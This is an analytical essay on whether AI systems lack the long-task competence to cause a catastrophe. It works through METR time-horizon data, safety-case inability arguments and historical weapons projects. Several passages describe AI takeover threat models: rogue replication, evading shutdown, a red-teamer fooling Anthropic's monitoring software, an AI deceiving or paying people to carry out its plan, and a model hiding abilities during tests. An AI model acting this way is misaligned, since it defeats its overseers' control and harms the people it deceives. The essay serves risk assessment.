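# How Much Task Competence an AI Would Need to Cause a Catastrophe

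## The argument and the terms it uses

AI risk researchers worry about disasters that an AI system might cause by itself, as well as disasters that people might cause with its help. The danger from a system acting by itself depends on its aims and its abilities. An inability argument says that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question, whatever its aims. Such arguments are attractive because abilities are easier to test than aims, but they may stop holding as AI systems become more capable.

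One inability argument is that an AI cannot yet cause a catastrophe by itself, because killing people on a vast scale would take skilled humans years and AI systems cannot yet complete tasks of that length. Nikola Jurkovic (2025) quantified this argument in *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the public debate about AI risk. The post's original title, "How likely is dangerous AI in the short term?", describes it better, because Jurkovic wanted to know whether AI could become dangerous within the next six months.

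According to his staff page, Jurkovic works on running evaluations, threat modelling and AI forecasting at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. He is also a co-author of the paper that introduced the measure at the centre of his argument, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. And he is no sceptic about AI progress. In a November 2026 edit to another of his posts, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he put his median date for artificial general intelligence at around the end of 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows things down. (He means a system that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022.)

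The argument has six steps:

1. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to be very competent at agentic tasks, meaning tasks in which the system chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal and reacts to what happens on the way.
2. Causing a catastrophe is very difficult. It would probably take many decades of skilled human labour, or even centuries.
3. As a cautious lower bound, take one labour-year: a year of full-time work by one skilled person, or 2,000 hours.
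4. An AI system therefore needs a time horizon of at least 2,000 hours. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.
5. When Jurkovic wrote, AI systems had a time horizon of about 2 hours.
6. They therefore fell short by a factor of 1,000.

That factor is the margin, which Jurkovic called "a pretty large buffer". The 2-hour figure is consistent with GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The unrounded figure gives a margin of about 880, which doesn't change the argument.

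Step 3 cautiously uses a single labour-year, one hundredth of Jurkovic's own estimate of a century of labour (200,000 hours), so that the conclusion does not depend on that estimate. A reader who thinks that a catastrophe would take five years of work rather than fifty can still accept everything that follows.

Steps 2 and 3 concern an amount of labour, while step 4 concerns a length of task. To get from one to the other, Jurkovic has to assume that no AI with a time horizon shorter than 2,000 hours can do a job that takes people 2,000 hours. He makes this assumption in one sentence and does not defend it separately. The labour-year bound is the whole claim that a catastrophe needs at least a certain number of labour-years and that an AI therefore needs a time horizon at least that long. Step 3's generous cut from a century to a year helps if the estimate of labour was too high, but not if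 it is wrong to equate labour with time horizon.

Jurkovic estimated that a margin of 1,000 equaled about five years of progress at the then-current pace, and then considered whether a breakthrough could close it in six months. He used two past breakthroughs as comparisons: the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and AlphaFold, a program that brought a sudden, large improvement in predicting the shapes of proteins. He put the chance of a one-year time horizon within six months below 2%, then raised it to about 3% to allow for possibilities he had not considered.

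The 2 hours in step 5 are now out of date. In November 2026, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that these measurements put recent models at about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the margin is down to about 50.

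### What the terms mean

Jurkovic defines a catastrophe as an event that kills 100 million people, more than one in every hundred alive, or is at least as bad. An AI that killed a million people would cause one of the worst disasters of the century, but this would fall below the threshold and so would not contradict the argument.

In an agentic task, each step depends on how the last one went. An example is ordering the materials for a chemical reaction, running it, finding out why it failed and trying again. Answering a student's question about how the reaction works is not agentic.

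A labour-year is the amount of work one person does in a year. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, which makes a labour-year about 2,000 hours. The work can be split among any number of people, so four people working for three months also spend one labour-year.

The term "time horizon" can be confusing. It describes how difficult a task an AI can do, measured by how long the task would take a person who does that kind of work. Suppose a bookkeeper who has never met the client needs ten minutes to check an invoice, two hours to prepare a tax return, and a month to sort out a bankrupt firm's accounts. An AI with a two-hour time horizon in bookkeeping would get most of the invoices and about half of the tax returns right, but it would almost never succeed with the bankrupt firm's accounts.

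METR's real tasks come mostly from software. Kwa and colleagues give examples: looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person one minute, writing a script that converts data from one format to another after working out the rules from examples takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR fits a curve to an AI's successes and failures on more than a hundred tasks, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. So when Jurkovic mentions a time horizon without naming a kind of task, he means software work of this kind. Time horizons can be very different for other tasks. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, at only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

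In the January 2026 METR note that gave the coffee figure, one of the measure's main authors described the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour, meaning work done one step after another, that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Many people misread it as the length of time the AI can run unattended, and METR addresses this mistake first in the FAQ on its results page. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so the AI in the example might finish a tax return in fifteen minutes and still have a two-hour time horizon. Leaving an AI running on invoices for a week does not give it a week-long time horizon.

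Step 4 requires an AI to be able to do work that would take a person a year. Misreading it as requiring the AI to work undisturbed for a year makes the argument sound more comforting than it is, because people would then have a year to notice. If an AI with the required ability worked five times as fast as a person and took no nights or weekends off, it would finish 2,000 hours of human work in about 17 days, plus whatever time deliveries, laboratory cultures and other physical processes take.

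Nobody has established what a 2,000-hour time horizon would mean in practice. The same METR note calls speculation about time horizons of months or years "fraught". METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months involve working with others. A three-year time horizon could mean that an AI matches a person who gets regular feedback from a manager over those three years, or one who works entirely alone. METR has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a human, so its measure can't distinguish between the two. An AI that sets out to cause a catastrophe presumably has no manager to consult, so step 4 makes most sense if the time horizon refers to working alone.

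### What the argument leaves out

Jurkovic's argument covers only catastrophes that autonomous AIs cause. He states this restriction, the main one, in a footnote to the argument's first sentence, where he assumes away misuse, "like bad actors using AIs to create very potent biological weapons".

He gives no reason, but the argument could hardly work without the restriction. A person who uses an AI to build a weapon does part of the work, often the part that requires keeping a long plan on track. The AI only has to supply what the person lacks, which may be a few hours of expert help. It doesn't follow that the AI needs a time horizon of 2,000 hours, even if the weapon takes many labour-years in total. So even if all six steps are correct, they don't show how much an AI could help a terrorist group or a government carry out its plans.

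The line between AI helping to cause a catastrophe and AI causing one by itself is not always sharp. In a list of forecasts running to July 2027, Jurkovic gave a 1% chance to the spread of an AI-enabled bioweapon that eventually kills more people than COVID did. He counted both weapons that AI agents substantially helped to make and weapons that they made and released entirely by themselves. He called the figure hard to estimate.

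### Doubts and objections

In the post's last footnote, Jurkovic wrote that there was plausibly "something fundamentally flawed" in mapping time horizons to dangerous levels of general capability. He also thought that progress in time horizons might naturally speed up, so that an AI that had mastered week-long tasks might suddenly be able to do year-long ones.

The footnote is attached to the phrase "unknown unknowns", the allowance that raised Jurkovic's estimate from under 2% to about 3%. Whatever the right size for that allowance, it makes sense to include the worry about sudden jumps in it, because a jump from a week to a year would bring the one-year time horizon sooner. The worry about the mapping from time horizons to danger doesn't fit there, because the 3% is the probability that AI reaches a one-year time horizon within six months. If time horizons are a poor guide to danger, that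 probability doesn't change, but the reason for caring about it disappears. A flaw in step 4 could therefore make the post's reassurance unfounded even if all its numbers are correct.

A reader who replied under the post shared its near-term optimism, giving less than a 5% chance of a large-scale AI catastrophe in the following six months, but did not find the argument compelling. That reader accepted the estimate of a year of labour but objected to step 4, arguing that the relevant test is the hardest irreducible task in the project, meaning one that can't be split into shorter pieces without losing what makes it hard. Another objection to step 4 is that a 50% success rate is the wrong standard, either too lax for a long plan or too strict for an AI that can keep trying. Doubts about whether a catastrophe requires competence at long tasks at all concern step 1, and doubts about the labour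 estimate concern steps 2 and 3. The objection that software tests are a poor guide to other kinds of work applies to step 5. Jurkovic's worry about sudden jumps doesn't challenge any of the six steps, but it does affect how long the margin in step 6 can be expected to last.

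## Why a catastrophe might need long-task competence, and when it might not

Jurkovic's argument begins with the claim that an AI would have to be very competent at agentic tasks to cause a catastrophe. He states this in one sentence and gives no reasons, but reasons are easy to find for an AI that deliberately sets out to kill people on that scale.

A plan of that size would have many steps, and most of them would depend on earlier ones. Suppose that each step succeeds 99% of the time and that any failure ruins the whole plan. A plan with 100 steps then works 37% of the time, while a plan with 1,000 steps works about once in 23,000 attempts. In real plans, someone who notices a mistake can often fix it. If the AI catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the 1,000-step plan also works 37% of the time. So an AI could be excellent at every step and still fail because it doesn't notice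 when something has gone wrong. An AI that does hard steps well may also blunder on easy ones. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR noted that earlier agents could solve many challenging hour-long coding tasks but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

The AI would also have to acquire resources, because it runs on a company's computers and owns no money or equipment. To do anything ambitious against the company's wishes, it would need computing power the company doesn't control, a way to pay for it, and probably people or machines to act for it in the physical world. It would have to keep these for as long as the plan lasted. METR uses the term "rogue replication" for the ability to acquire and keep the resources to operate independently of humans, and to evade attempts to shut the operation down.

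People would also try to stop the AI, whereas someone who spends a year writing an operating system rarely has determined opponents. Banks look for fraud, police investigate crimes, and AI companies monitor their own systems, and a longer plan gives them all more time to notice something. METR expected that an AI hiding from law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams would need to be reliable at much more complex operations than agents could manage at the time.

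An experiment inside Anthropic suggests that an AI's planning could expose it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had been monitoring their notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models still reason about hard tasks in ordinary language, which a company can monitor, so METR concluded that disabling the monitors would be very hard for current models.

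Finally, an AI could practise parts of a plan in private, but it could not rehearse the whole catastrophe, because a failed attempt would alert the world. A programmer, by contrast, can run the code, read the error message and try again many times. This difference matters because current AI agents are strongest where they can easily check their work. METR found in spring 2026 that, where progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. The gap remained in November, when Faisal reported that models fell short of people on work that requires judgement rather than a checkable answer.

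All this makes it plausible that a deliberate catastrophe would take a lot of competence, but it is a weaker case for measuring that competence by task length. Longer tasks usually contain more steps and more chances to go wrong, but METR's tasks mostly lack the other difficulties. Nathan Witkin, drawing on METR's own published list, complains in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other agents to compete or coordinate with, seldom require the careful use of a scarce resource, and seldom punish a single mistake.

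For Jurkovic's purposes, this errs on the side of caution. If a real plan is harder than a software task of the same length, an AI might need more than a 2,000-hour time horizon on METR's tasks to carry out a 2,000-hour plan. METR reasoned similarly in its 2025 evaluation, treating test results as a rough upper bound on what agents could do in the real world.

### Carlsmith's three properties

The idea that only a very competent AI could cause a catastrophe is older than the time-horizon measure. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) described the kind of system people should worry about. His concern was the permanent disempowerment of humanity rather than a number of deaths. He estimated a roughly 5% chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause this by 2070. A year later, he raised his estimate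 to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's dangerous system has three properties. It has advanced capabilities, meaning it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political or military strategy, and persuasion. It engages in agentic planning, meaning it uses a model of the world to make plans in pursuit of objectives, and carries them out. It has strategic awareness, meaning its model of the world is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or lost power over people.

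Removing the properties one at a time shows what each adds. Without advanced capabilities, a system might scheme but achieve nothing. Without agentic planning, it might be extremely knowledgeable but have no use for power. Carlsmith's example is a language model that writes an excellent business plan because someone asked for one, not because the plan would promote any objective of its own. Without strategic awareness, a system can plan very well, but its model of the world may be too narrow to include any power worth seizing. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, modeled only the game, so it could not consider what would happen if someone switched it off.

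The combination worries Carlsmith because a system with all three properties might try to spread, unlike nuclear contamination, which is merely hard to clean up. The system might also anticipate what people would do to stop it. People would then have to plan against an opponent, and so would the AI, which makes a catastrophe hard for it to cause.

Jurkovic's first step roughly corresponds to Carlsmith's agentic planning plus some of his advanced capabilities. Jurkovic's argument leaves out strategic awareness, but this makes little difference to an inability argument, since a system that lacks the competence is safe whether or not it understands power. More importantly, none of Carlsmith's properties involves the length of a task. He explicitly doesn't assume that a planner has long-term objectives or plans continuously, and he allows that it could consist of many interacting parts, none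 of which is a planner by itself. He also doesn't assume that a single system has to take over, and the disempowerment in his argument comes from power-seeking in aggregate.

Carlsmith also doubted that any capability threshold was both necessary and sufficient for danger. He chose conditions on the "necessary" side, knowing they would include some systems too weak to threaten anybody. Jurkovic's 2,000 hours is also meant to be a necessary condition, but the two thresholds are used for different purposes. Setting Carlsmith's a bit too low would make people worry about some harmless systems, while setting Jurkovic's too high would make them feel safe with a dangerous one.

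### Inability arguments in safety assessments

People who assess AI systems already had a standard form for this kind of reasoning when Jurkovic wrote his post. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could use to show that a system is safe, and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet. A control argument is that the robber is in jail, a trustworthiness argument is that the robber doesn't steal, and a deference argument is that the head of the security firm says the diamond is secure. An inability argument has to work even if someone lifts every restriction on the AI and publishes it for anyone to download.

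Making such an argument properly takes several steps:

1. A red team, meaning a group that plays the part of the attacker, lists the strategies by which the AI or its users could cause the harm.
2. The team designs proxy tasks. These are safe tests, chosen so that an AI that fails them could not carry out the strategies.
3. The developer trains the AI on the proxy tasks, for example by showing it how humans do them, and checks that it still fails. This guards against abilities that ordinary use doesn't bring out, including ones that the AI is deliberately hiding.
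4. The developer shows that the AI won't gain the ability after release, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as users and the AI itself would be.

Clymer and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety. An AI should fail even much easier versions of the dangerous task, because people keep finding ways to make a model more capable after its release.

Jurkovic's argument is a short version of this procedure. It uses the time horizon as a single proxy task for every strategy, and the factor of 1,000 as the margin of safety. Skipping the list of strategies is convenient because nobody has to think of every possible attack. But a red team with a list can assess how much work each strategy involves and which parts are difficult. Without one, Jurkovic has to rely on the general claim that every strategy takes at least a labour-year, which a single exception would refute.

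Clymer and colleagues thought inability arguments could be very strong but rated them weak on scalability, meaning that they stop working as systems become more useful. An AI that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) also predicts that future systems will likely exceed whatever threshold an inability argument relies on, and that developers will then have to show that a system wouldn't cause harm even though it could.

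In 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that AI systems seemed "utterly incapable" of tasks such as escaping to an unmonitored server or supporting themselves on the internet. Only two years later, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents used inside leading AI companies plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

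METR has also used time horizons in inability arguments, with a much lower number than Jurkovic's. In a November 2025 evaluation, it asked whether OpenAI's next six months of work could produce a model capable of rogue replication or of speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, both of which METR sees as precursors of an AI takeover. METR extrapolated OpenAI's progress, allowed for the possibility that the company already had better models in-house, and arrived at a deliberately pessimistic estimate of a 13-hour-and-25-minute time horizon by April 2026. It rounded this up to 20 hours for safety and judged that even this was below what either precursor would require. It had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5 earlier that year.

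For example, METR thought a skilled programmer would need more than 20 hours to write a program that tells people when and where to go stargazing. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed at this task in all five attempts.

METR judged that a time horizon of 20 hours was too short for the precursor abilities, but it did not say what length would be enough. The AI systems of November 2026 have time horizons of about a working week, roughly twice as long. METR's judgement therefore doesn't cover them, though exceeding 20 hours doesn't prove that they have the precursor abilities. Arguing that they lack these abilities now requires different evidence, such as their weaknesses in stealth and strategic judgement.

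A 40-hour time horizon is therefore well below Jurkovic's 2,000 hours but already above the highest level that METR had ruled out. The two figures are compatible because Jurkovic asked when an AI could do the whole job, while METR asked when it could do something that would make the whole job much more likely. METR's question is better for deciding when to take precautions, because an AI that can speed up research tenfold might help to build a successor with a 2,000-hour time horizon, and it would be late to start preparing by the time anyone measured that successor.

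Developers also set thresholds that don't mention task length. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic set one at the point where AI would double its pace of research, fitting two years of progress into one. Before crossing it, the company plans to strengthen its defences against theft of its AI and start monitoring all of its internal AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to check. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR estimated that progress as of October was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

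Whether this puts Anthropic over its own line is a matter of interpretation. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company appeared to have crossed it already. A threshold like this at least concerns something that matters directly, whereas a time horizon is a proxy for it. But it is hard to measure, and the range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough that Anthropic may clearly not have crossed the line yet or may have crossed it some time ago.

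### When a person supplies the plan

In misuse, unlike the cases so far where the AI acts alone, a person keeps the long plan on track, and the AI only has to do the parts the people can't. Five skilled people can do a person-year of work in ten weeks. If they lack only a specialist whose part would take two weeks, an AI with a time horizon of about 80 hours could do that part. An AI with a shorter time horizon might be enough if the five can check its work and tell it where it went wrong.

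The best evidence on how much AI helps comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked.

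Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, including search engines and videos, but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI models beforehand.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold.

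The detailed results look slightly better for AI. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without AI, though this just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

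Both groups of participants rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often made errors when participants needed specific materials.

The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (more than 17% versus about 5%). On several tests, they came close to human experts or beat them. So AI could supply much of the knowledge that these novices lacked. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that knowledge wasn't the main obstacle in the laboratory, where people also needed manual skill and had to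 carry out procedures that lasted for days.

Someone defending Jurkovic could cite this trial as partial support. The work still has to get done, AI help didn't enable novices to do it, and the long part of the work remained difficult. That is a fair conclusion about beginners working alone with models from the summer of 2025. The trial is weaker evidence about models with time horizons many times longer, and very weak evidence about trained teams. A team that can already do most of the work might benefit more from AI than novices do because it can tell good advice from bad, or it might benefit less because it needs less advice.

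Even if the reassurance is justified, it comes from the limits of people. Nothing in the trial suggests that an AI needs a 2,000-hour time horizon to make the difference for someone misusing it. The first step of the argument is false for misuse. Jurkovic restricts his claim to autonomous AIs, but a reader who overlooks this could easily conclude that an AI isn't dangerous until it can cause a catastrophe by itself.

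### When the AI gets people to do the work

Jurkovic's restriction doesn't exclude an AI that has a harmful aim of its own and gets people to do some of the work by persuading, deceiving or paying them. Human leaders routinely delegate work too. The head of a construction company, for example, doesn't lay bricks and may spend only a few hours a month on any one building.

Safety researchers have considered this possibility for some time. Carlsmith lists persuasion and manipulation among the tasks that bring power. One of the proxy tasks Clymer and colleagues suggest is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small jobs for pay. They meant it as a first test of whether an AI could gather resources and power by itself.

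If delegation works, an AI needs to do much less than a labour-year of work itself. It could divide a project into pieces that look innocent, hire a different person for each, and spend its own time giving instructions and checking results. The people it hired could stay with a task for months, and they would have the hands, bank accounts and legal identities that the AI lacks.

One reply is that managing a year-long project is itself a year-long task, even if the work is delegated. The manager has to remember what each piece is for, notice when one fails, and change the rest of the plan to fit. If the workers don't know the real purpose, only the AI can do this. Delegation also makes secrecy harder, since every new recruit might become suspicious and talk. METR found AI agents weak in the abilities they would need most here, which are stealth, strategic judgement and understanding what other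 people are thinking, so these agents are unlikely to be able to run a conspiracy.

The reply is convincing for an AI that can manage only an afternoon's work, but less so as a defence of 2,000 hours. A manager who supervises a year of other people's labour does far less than a year of work, and can keep much of the plan in written notes. The AI might also find one capable person who shares its aim, or believes a false version of it, and leave the managing to that person. Delegation therefore narrows the first step to the claim that the AI must be competent at whatever it can't hand over. Nobody knows how long a task that is, but it could be much shorter than a year.

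### When nobody plans the catastrophe

An AI can also cause harm without intending to. Suppose people put AI systems in charge of something many lives depend on, such as a power grid or a food supply chain, and the systems make a serious mistake. Human engineers already did the long work of building the grid, so an AI with the authority to run it could cause a catastrophe without being able to complete long tasks itself. An AI with a short time horizon may even be more dangerous in this role than one with a long time horizon, because it may be more likely to make such a mistake.

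Carlsmith replies that a system that isn't seeking power does damage the way a crashing plane or a melting reactor does. It won't resist being switched off, so it is hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it became enormous. The definition of a catastrophe also supports this reply, because an accident would have to kill 100 million people to qualify, and most accidents kill far fewer.

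But containment depends on people being able to take over again, and they may not be able to if they have not kept up the old skills and equipment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some critical event triggers a catastrophe. It classes this risk as unintentional and involving many AI systems, and lists the competence required as "variable". So the first step does not hold as a general rule for accidents. An accidental catastrophe is unlikely today because of how large it would have to be and because people can still step in, and neither of these is a limit on AI's time horizon.

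*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route that needs neither an accident nor a plot. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of US economic output goes to paying workers, who spend their wages on what they want, so companies produce it. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep citizens reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say.

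Companies would hand over decisions to AI systems because competitors who did so were faster and cheaper. Pressure from other areas would make it difficult to resist in any one area. For example, companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to influence politics and public opinion. In the milder version, people remain rich but lose their influence. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities. The severe version would clearly count as a catastrophe in Jurkovic's sense. Whether the milder one is as bad as 100 million deaths depends on how much one values humanity's control over its future.

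A defender can point out that this story still requires very competent AI, even though no AI in it has to carry out a long plan to harm anyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence because machines become more competitive in almost all of society's functions, and many of those functions involve work that lasts for years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. On that assumption, AI systems would probably pass a 2,000-hour time horizon well before people had lost control of their institutions.

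This reply is good but not conclusive. An employer can replace most of an office's staff with AI systems that handle day-long tasks, keeping a few human managers to connect those tasks. People then retain some influence, but perhaps not much, and they lose the bargaining power that came from being needed in large numbers. So the first step may hold here in a looser form. Gradual disempowerment probably requires AI that is competent at long tasks, but no single system has to use that competence to try to cause a catastrophe.

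The slow route hardly matters for Jurkovic's six-month forecast, because it would take much longer than that. It matters more to anyone using the labour-year bound as a general test of safety. Clymer and colleagues warn that inability arguments are generally impractical for large collections of AI systems, and Kulveit and colleagues are worried about such a collection, with no single system in charge.

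## How many years of human labour a catastrophe would take

In his second step, Jurkovic claims that causing a catastrophe would take many decades, or even centuries, of skilled labour. He doesn't explain where this estimate comes from. It is also less labour than it sounds, because a firm with 100 employees does a century of work every year.

The argument requires only that a catastrophe take at least one labour-year. That bound looks cautious because the estimate of the labour needed is larger. If the estimate is a guess, nobody knows how cautious the bound is. One way to check the estimate is to look at what people have achieved, or failed to achieve, with known amounts of labour.

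### Five projects and what they cost

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, has the best records. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to show that employment rose from almost nothing in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 in June 1944. This commonly quoted figure leaves out everyone who had already left or had yet to arrive. About 20% of the construction workers at Hanford, one of the two largest sites, left in an average month. Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, and the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of more than 500,000 over five years.

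Both totals count people, many of whom stayed only a few months, so they don't measure the amount of labour. If employment climbed steadily to its peak and then declined somewhat until the end of the war, the project used roughly 200,000 labour-years. Suppliers' labour would add to that figure. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* says that the people involved indirectly probably outnumbered the direct staff.

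Counting only the scientists and engineers would give a much lower figure, because most of the Manhattan Project's employees built or ran factories. Wellerstein estimates that Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had at most a couple of thousand people, so it accounted for no more than about 5,000 labour-years. The usual estimates are that the two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people.

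The Soviet biological weapons programme was probably larger. It began in 1928, and *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates its massive expansion to the end of 1971. Russia later admitted that the programme had continued until March 1992. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts its total staff at about 70,000, relying on Kenneth Alibek, a senior official who defected. About 40,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and only 9,000 of those were scientists or engineers. If the whole programme employed an average of 25,000 to 70,000 people over the twenty years from 1972 to 1992, it used 500,000 to 1.4 million labour-years.

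The Soviet Union never used these weapons in a major war. The best-known deaths came from a 1979 accident in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 68 people, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is a better comparison in one respect, because its leader wanted to bring about the apocalypse. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive known outside a government. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. But an inner circle of roughly a dozen people carried out the attacks, while ordinary members helped, often unknowingly.

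A dozen Aum members working for five years makes 60 labour-years, though they were also running the cult and so did not spend all their time on weapons. A generous upper figure is 2,000 labour-years, which assumes that all of the roughly 400 Aum activists arrested by the Japanese police had worked on weapons full time for five years. The number of arrests comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995).

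Aum's biological attacks are not known to have harmed anyone. Its chemical attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo subway in 1995, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*.

The other two projects were computer attacks. Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), by the security company Symantec, estimated that a core team of five to ten people wrote it in six months, which is 2.5 to 5 labour-years. The estimate leaves out managers, testers and the people who set up copies of the target's equipment, as well as the spies, whom Symantec couldn't count.

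SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian Nuclear Facility* cites a Dutch newspaper's report that an engineer recruited in 2005 helped get Stuxnet into the plant. The newspaper also put the development cost at $1 billion to $2 billion. At $250,000 per labour-year, that would buy 4,000 to 8,000 labour-years, over a thousand times Symantec's estimate. Two security experts doubted the cost figure, but even if it is ten times too high, the core team did only a small part of the work.

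Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, 2010) thought Stuxnet could have broken them but were not certain.

NotPetya was malicious software that spread from Ukraine to more than 60 other countries in June 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) accuses four of the six military intelligence officers of developing parts of NotPetya. The charges do not include the development time. If each of the four spent six months to two years on this, they did 2 to 8 labour-years of work, not counting any unnamed colleagues.

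The attack cost three victims nearly $1 billion. One of them, a hospital system in Pennsylvania, lost its most important computer systems for about a week. A 2026 analysis from the Irregular Warfare Initiative could trace about $4.9 billion of the commonly estimated $10 billion in worldwide losses to particular victims.

| Project | Estimated labour-years | Harm done or intended | How firm the figures are |
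|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | About 200,000, of which at most 5,000 at Los Alamos | 110,000 to 210,000 deaths | Good headcounts; the labour total is a rough calculation from them |
| Soviet biological weapons programme, 1972–92 | 500,000 to 1.4 million | Preparation for a major war; at least 68 deaths, from an accident | Soft; the headcount comes from a defector and average staffing is a guess |
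| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–95 | 60 to 2,000 | Mass killing intended; 21 deaths in two chemical attacks | Very soft; nobody has published a staff total for the weapons work |
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | 2.5 to 8,000 | About 1,000 centrifuges possibly destroyed; no known deaths | Low end covers the core team only; high end rests on a disputed cost |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 2 to 8 | $4.9 billion to $10 billion in losses; no deaths alleged in the indictment | Number of developers comes from an indictment; time spent is a guess |

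Jurkovic's range of decades to centuries of labour falls in the middle of the table. The two projects that produced weapons for mass killing used far more. Aum used a comparable amount and killed 21 people in its two chemical attacks, while the computer attacks may have used less and aren't known to have killed anyone. These cases don't contradict his estimate, though it looks low for anyone who has to build the means of killing from scratch.

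### The deadliest events in history

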